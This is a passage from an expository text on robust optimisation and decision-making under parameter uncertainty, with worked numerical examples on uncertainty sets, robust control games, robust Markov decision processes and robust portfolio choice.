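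An uncertainty set for a positive parameter can limit the deviation t − ln t − 1, where t is the parameter divided by its estimate. This deviation is zero at t = 1 and grows without limit as t approaches zero, so every value in the set is positive. Close to t = 1 it is approximately ½(t − 1)², so the set can be compared with an ordinary interval. For an estimate of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.8, the interval with κ = 1.645 runs from −0.32 to 2.32, and the matching positive set runs from 0.19 to 2.95.

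Tanaka and colleagues also derive a probability guarantee for independent lognormal parameters and test the set on planning the operation of solar panels with a battery. The set suits parameters whose sign is certain. The expected excess return of a share can be negative, so a set that excluded negative values would be optimistic.

### Heavy tails and small samples

The normal approximation from the central limit theorem needs large samples when rare outcomes matter. Suppose an activity earns 1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 100 on the other day, so that its true mean is −0.01. The loss is absent from 78% of 25-day samples. In those samples the estimated mean is 1 with an estimated standard error of zero, so the ellipsoid is a single point for any κ. A relative-entropy ball around the observed outcomes also contains only one distribution, with all its weight on 1. A type-1 Wasserstein ball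 includes the true distribution once its radius reaches 1.01, but the 25 observations give no basis for choosing that radius.

An analyst who knows the variance can use Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability of an error of at least k standard deviations, in either direction, by 1/k². Kuhn and colleagues show that this bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. A distribution that puts probability 1/(2k²) at k standard deviations on each side of the mean, and the rest at the mean, attains it. The bound is far too cautious for averages of many observations with moderate tails.

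V is usually an estimate, even when the data are Gaussian. For one decision fixed in advance, the analyst replaces the Gaussian quantile with the Student's t quantile, which makes little difference. A set that protects every decision at once needs a much larger correction, which Harold Hotelling worked out in 1931. The table gives the 95% radii for ten parameters estimated by averages.

| Observations | One decision | Every decision |
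|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.73 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 1.70 | 5.8 |
| 120 | 1.66 | 4.6 |
| V known | 1.645 | 4.3 |

The gap arises because some combination of the ten parameters will look much more precisely measured than it is, and an optimiser tends to favour such combinations. With ten or fewer observations, the estimated V gives some combinations a standard error of exactly zero, so the robust rule applies no deduction to them.

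When the shop estimates the standard deviation of demand as well as its mean, the factor in its safety stock rises from 0.84 to 0.88. Together with the 5% increase for the uncertain mean, this raises the safety stock by about 10%.

### A parameter that drifts

The formula σ²/n for the error variance assumes that θ was the same throughout the sample. Suppose instead that θ changes each day by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that single outcomes have a standard deviation of 4, as in the earlier illustration. The average of the last n days then has two errors as an estimate of today's θ:

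- noise, with variance 16/n, which falls as n grows;
- drift, with variance of approximately 0.01 × n/3, which rises as n grows.

With 2,500 days, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.08, but the actual one is 2.9, so the ellipsoid would be about 36 times too narrow in every direction. The best plain average uses only about the last 70 days and has a standard error of 0.68. The best linear filter weights recent days more heavily and lowers it to 0.63. This is about what 40 days would give if θ were constant, and adding older data can't lower it further.

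The analyst can still use an ellipsoid if V includes the drift. But V then stops shrinking, so the adjustment for estimation error never becomes negligible. Lam's large-sample argument for the plug-in rule also does not apply, because it assumes independent draws from one distribution. The daily drift is hard to estimate because its standard deviation of 0.1 is tiny next to daily noise of 4, and it becomes visible only over long periods. Until then, the analyst has to choose how much old data to trust largely by judgement.

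## Decisions repeated over time

When θ may drift, the imagined opponent who chooses it can have more or less freedom to change it. One opponent picks a single wrong θ and keeps it forever, while another can pick a new θ from the uncertainty set in every period. The second can always choose the first's θ every time, so planning against it is at least as pessimistic.

### One wrong parameter or a new one each period

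Suppose the decision-maker fixes her decisions x₁, x₂, … in advance, and let X be their sum. With an ellipsoid, the total payoff loses

- κ√(X'VX) if θ is the same in every period;
- κ√(x₁'Vx₁) + κ√(x₂'Vx₂) + … if the opponent can change it.

The deductions for a fixed θ and a changing θ are equal when she repeats the same decision. In the running example, if she chooses one unit of activity one and then one unit of activity two, the deduction is 0.82κ under a fixed θ and 1.00κ under a changing one. The gap is larger if she buys a unit of activity one and later sells a unit short. The deduction is then zero under a fixed θ, because the error cancels, and 1.6κ under a changing one.

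The gap widens further when the player can learn. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example in which a player chooses between two actions in every second period. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and an opponent decides which is which. If the opponent decides once, the player tosses a coin the first time, sees the result and chooses correctly from then on. With future rewards discounted by 10% a period, this earns 4.29 on average, compared with 4.74 for someone who knew the answer from the start. If the opponent decides afresh each time, past results are useless, and the player can do no better than toss a coin every time, which earns 2.37 on average.

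The appropriate opponent depends on the problem. A shop that sells in the same town every week faces one unknown demand, while a travelling shop that visits a new town each week may know equally little about each town. In *IID*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) call the first kind of experiment identical and the second only indistinguishable, and argue that Bayesian models cannot separate the two.

### Robust control as a game

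In a control problem, today's decision also changes tomorrow's situation. Let z be the state of a system, such as the gap between inflation and its target, and let u be the decision. The state moves according to

zₜ₊₁ = azₜ + buₜ + cwₜ₊₁,

where w is a disturbance that the opponent chooses after seeing u. The decision-maker wants a small total of Rz² + Qu², with each later period discounted by a factor β. If the shocks in her model are standard normal, shifting their mean by w has a relative entropy of w²/2, so at the price 1/λ the opponent pays w²/(2λ). QuantEcon's *Robustness*, a lecture in a free online course on computational economics, solves this game for systems of any size.

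For one dimension, suppose the worst-case loss from next period onwards is Lz². One step back in time works as follows.

1. Let y = az + bu be the next state without a disturbance. The opponent maximises L(y + cw)² − w²/(2λ). If 2λc²L is below 1, the best disturbance is w = 2λcLy/(1 − 2λc²L), and the maximum is My², where M = L/(1 − 2λc²L).
2. The decision-maker minimises Rz² + Qu² + βM(az + bu)². Her best response is u = −Fz, where F = βabM/(Q + βb²M).
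3. The loss for this period onwards is again a multiple of z², and the new multiple is R + βa²QM/(Q + βb²M).

Repeating these steps until L stops changing gives the rule for an endless problem.

Take a = b = c = R = Q = 1, β = 0.95 and λ = 0.1. In the last period the loss is z², so L = 1. One period earlier, M is 1/0.8 = 1.25 and F is 0.54. Starting from z = 1, she lowers the state by 0.54 to 0.46, and the opponent raises it by 0.11. L for this period is 1.54. The next two steps back give 1.68 and 1.71, and L converges to 1.712.

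| λ | L | Response F | Worst disturbance, per unit of state | Extra loss if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.604 | 0.604 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1.712 | 0.712 | 0.150 | 2% |
| 0.20 | 1.877 | 0.877 | 0.369 | 12% |
| 0.24 | 1.972 | 0.972 | 0.491 | 21% |
| above 0.25 | infinite | – | – | – |

The robust controller acts more strongly than the ordinary one, whereas the robust investor mostly took smaller positions. Disturbances do more harm when the state is already far from zero, so the robust controller uses more effort to bring it back quickly.

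The last row shows the breakdown point. Each unit of w² costs the opponent 1/(2λ) and adds c²L to the loss. Once c²L is larger than the cost, a bigger disturbance is always better for the opponent, and no decision keeps the loss finite. With λ = 0.3 the cost is 1.67. L is 1 in the last period and 1.70 in the one before, so the opponent already wins a three-period game. QuantEcon's code checks for this and stops with an error. (QuantEcon writes the charge as θw², so its θ is 1/(2λ). Its formulas for random shocks fit a price of 2θ per unit of entropy, although the text gives θ.)

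The size of the worst disturbance is a better guide to how much doubt is reasonable than the breakdown point, which is a property of the mathematics. At λ = 0.1 the worst disturbance is 0.15 times the state, so the system behaves as if the coefficient a were 1.15 instead of 1. If the standard error of a is 0.1, that is a shift of 1.5 standard errors. At λ = 0.24 the shift would be almost five standard errors, which is hard to justify. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent use detection-error probabilities for the same kind of check.

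Adding random shocks does not change the response F. The opponent's best distribution is still Gaussian, with the mean shift above, but its variance is now 1/(1 − 2λc²L), whereas with a linear payoff the opponent shifted only the mean. The variance is 1.5 at λ = 0.1 and 19 at λ = 0.24. Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, show that the decision-maker can still solve the problem in two steps, first as if she knew the future and then with forecasts in place of the unknown values. Doubts about the model change only those forecasts.

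### Plans that survive new information

The recursion works because the opponent's penalty has a separate term for each period's disturbance. With an arbitrary uncertainty set, a plan that is optimal against the worst case at the start can stop being optimal when the problem is solved again partway through.

Suppose a bag holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the decision-maker wins a prize. If not, she bets on red or black and wins if she is right.

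A third of the balls are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A decision maker who maximises her worst-case chance of winning will bet on red or black after learning whether the drawn ball is yellow, and a yellow ball wins either way. Before the draw, she plans to bet on black, because that plan wins on every black or yellow ball, which gives a probability of 2/3 whatever the proportions. Planning to bet on red wins on red and yellow balls, which could be as few as 1/3 of the total. She then learns that the ball is not yellow. The chance that it is black could now be as low as zero, while the chance that it is red is at least 1/3, so she switches to red. The switch lowers the worst case of her whole plan from 2/3 to 1/3.

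*Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) identifies the condition under which a plan that is optimal today remains optimal tomorrow. The set of priors must be rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of one prior's distribution for the next piece of news and another prior's distribution for what follows it. The decision-maker can then work backwards, taking the worst case one step at a time. She updates each prior separately by Bayes' rule.

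Meeting the condition can weaken the guarantee. In the bag, the chance of yellow lies between 0 and 2/3, and so does the chance of black given "not yellow". A rectangular set has to allow every pair of values from these ranges, including 60 yellow balls with a black share of 2/3 among the other 30. That pair leaves only 10 red balls, although she knows there are 30. With the larger set she is consistent, because she plans to bet on red from the start and keeps to it, but her guarantee is 1/3 instead of 2/3.

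An ellipsoid over several periods has the same problem. Suppose a shop has twelve monthly estimates with independent errors and equal standard errors s, and takes one unit each month. An ellipsoid over all twelve deducts 3.5κs from the year's payoff. The smallest rectangular set containing it, a box, deducts 12κs. The shop could cut the monthly radius to 0.29κ to get the same deduction as the ellipsoid. This seems sensible to me, since the set's coverage matters less than the loss it guards against. The adjustment is exact only when the stakes are equal across months.

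The decision-maker could instead keep her original plan and bet on black even after hearing "not yellow", because yellow would have paid. Some theories of choice allow this, but it means that a prize she can no longer win affects her choice.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a standard model for repeated decisions. In each period the system is in one of several states, and the decision-maker picks an action and receives a reward. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a robust version, the decision-maker knows only that those probabilities lie in a set.

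Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) developed the version in which the opponent picks the probabilities separately for every state and action. The value v(s) of being in state s then satisfies

v(s) = the maximum over actions of [the minimum over permitted probabilities of (expected reward + β × expected value of the next state)].

This is the ordinary recursion with one extra minimisation at each step, so standard algorithms still work. Because the set is rectangular, the result is the same whether the opponent fixes the probabilities once or changes them every period.

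Most estimated models aren't rectangular. If one unknown wear rate affects a machine in all its states, the worst rate in one state may be the best in another, but a rectangular set lets the opponent choose a different rate in each state. A single budget for the total error over all states is not rectangular either, as *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out. Without rectangularity, the best policy may depend on the whole history, and even finding the worst case for a given policy can be computationally intractable. Conversely, Grand-Clément proves that the recursion gives the right answer for every choice of rewards only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, apart from points that never matter to the opponent.

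*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) studies one compromise, a set in which a few common factors drive all the probabilities and the opponent picks each factor separately. In simulations, policies based on this set were less conservative than those based on a set that is rectangular over states, and the two performed similarly when the estimated probabilities were right.

### Investing with an uncertain growth rate

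In Robert Merton's investment problem, an investor can continuously adjust her holding of one risky asset, whose price grows at a constant average rate with random fluctuations. Let θ be the growth rate in excess of the riskless rate, σ the volatility and γ her risk aversion. If she knows θ, she invests the fraction θ/(γσ²) of her wealth in the asset. With θ = 6% a year, σ = 18% and γ = 3, that is 62%.

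*Robust Portfolio Rules and Asset Pricing* (Maenhout, 2004) adds an opponent who can lower the growth rate at every moment, with a penalty of 1/ψ per unit of entropy. The earlier static argument then gives a deduction of (ψ/2)σ²x² for an investor holding the fraction x. This has the same form as the risk term (γ/2)σ²x², so the best fraction is θ̂/((γ + ψ)σ²).

With a fixed penalty, the fraction of her wealth that the investor holds in shares would change as she got richer, so Maenhout scales the penalty to remove that effect. Robustness sharply reduces the demand for shares, and with parameters he considers reasonable, the model produces an equity premium (the extra return on shares over safe assets) of 4% to 6%. For ψ = 3, the investor in the example holds 31% of her wealth in shares and acts as if θ were 3%.

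Biagini and Pınar (2015), in *The Robust Merton Problem of an Ambiguity Averse Investor*, use an ellipsoid of growth rates instead. As under the set rule in the portfolio example, the investor scales down the plug-in portfolio. She multiplies it by (H − ε)/H, where H is the estimated Sharpe ratio and ε is the radius. The opponent may change the growth rates at any time, but the worst ones are constant because the investor's portfolio never changes. As in the repeated-decision case above, changing the parameter does no extra harm.

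If ε is κ standard errors after T years of data, it equals κ/√T. With H = 1/3, κ = 1 and 36 years of data, ε is 1/6 and the rule also gives 31%. The two rules respond differently to more data, and both differ from a Bayesian rule.

### A Bayesian who expects to learn

Suppose the Bayesian's current belief about θ is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, and she cares about her wealth in h years. She will update the belief as returns arrive. Solving her problem exactly gives the fraction

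m/(γσ² + (γ − 1)vh).

The extra term appears because an error in θ is repeated every year and does not average out. If γ is above 1, she holds less than the Merton fraction, and the reduction grows with the horizon. If γ is below 1, she holds more, and if γ is 1, the uncertainty about θ makes no difference. The table assumes a flat prior, an estimate of 6% in both columns and the parameters above.

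| Rule | 36 years of data | 144 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| Merton, estimate taken as exact | 62% | 62% |
| Maenhout, ψ = 3 | 31% | 31% |
| Ellipsoid, κ = 1 | 31% | 46% |
| Bayesian, 10-year horizon | 52% | 59% |
| Bayesian, 30-year horizon | 40% | 54% |

Maenhout's rule does not depend on the amount of data because its opponent distorts the returns themselves, whose variance does not shrink with more data. The rule suits an investor who doubts that past growth will continue, but it describes plain estimation error poorly unless she lowers ψ as data accumulate.

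The sign of γ − 1 also matters in *Model Ambiguity versus Model Misspecification in Dynamic Portfolio Choice and Asset Pricing* (Balter, Maenhout and Xing, 2023), which finds that robust investors with γ above 1 fear that good years follow good years and bad years follow bad ones, which makes hedging over time impossible. Investors with γ = 1 are unaffected by this kind of misspecification. The Bayesian's forecasts have the same persistence, because a good year raises her estimate of θ.

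Xepapadeas and Vardas (2004) show in *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings* that robustness can increase total risky holdings when there are two risky assets. In the earlier example of two highly correlated shares, an investor who distrusts the second estimate enough to drop that share raises her total from 0.16 to 0.20.

### Paying to learn

An investor can see share prices without owning shares, but a company usually learns how profitable an activity is only by trying it. A Bayesian may therefore try an activity despite an expected loss, for the information it provides.

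Suppose the payoff per run has a prior mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and single outcomes have a standard deviation of 4. A trial of 25 runs loses 5 on average. The decision maker then continues only if the updated mean is positive, which gains an average of 0.14 for each later run available. The trial is worthwhile if at least 36 more runs are possible, and with 100 more its average net gain is about 9.

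If the set contains any negative θ, the set rule never allows such a trial, because every run loses money on average under that θ and any plan that includes a trial therefore has a worst case below zero. This is true even when θ is fixed and the decision-maker could learn it, however many runs remain. Without a trial, she collects no data and her set never shrinks. This seems to me the most serious drawback of the worst-case rule when decisions repeat. Minimax regret is less affected, because it also counts the gains she misses by never trying.

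A decision-maker can combine robustness with learning by starting from several priors and updating each one. Suppose the prior means for activity one range from −1 to 1, each with a variance of 1. With the estimate of 1.0 and standard error of 0.8, the posterior means range from 0.22 to 1.00. With four times the data and the same estimate, they range from 0.72 to 1.00. The width of the range shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, faster than a confidence interval does. However, this set of priors is not rectangular, so the decision-maker may abandon her plans, as in the example with the bag.

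*Robust estimation and control under commitment* involves a similar choice, in control problems with hidden states that the decision-maker has to infer from signals. In the basic version, the concern for robustness fades over time. Hansen and Sargent (2005) made it last, but had to accept beliefs about the hidden states that are inconsistent over time. Knox (2002) develops a theory of an investor who dislikes uncertainty and learns from past returns, and argues that there had been no adequate general theory of such choices.

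Part of the difficulty is that the best learning policy may depend on the whole history. Grand-Clément shows that, because later rewards are discounted, a policy that learns for a limited number of periods and then stops adapting can come as close to the best as desired, though greater accuracy requires more periods.
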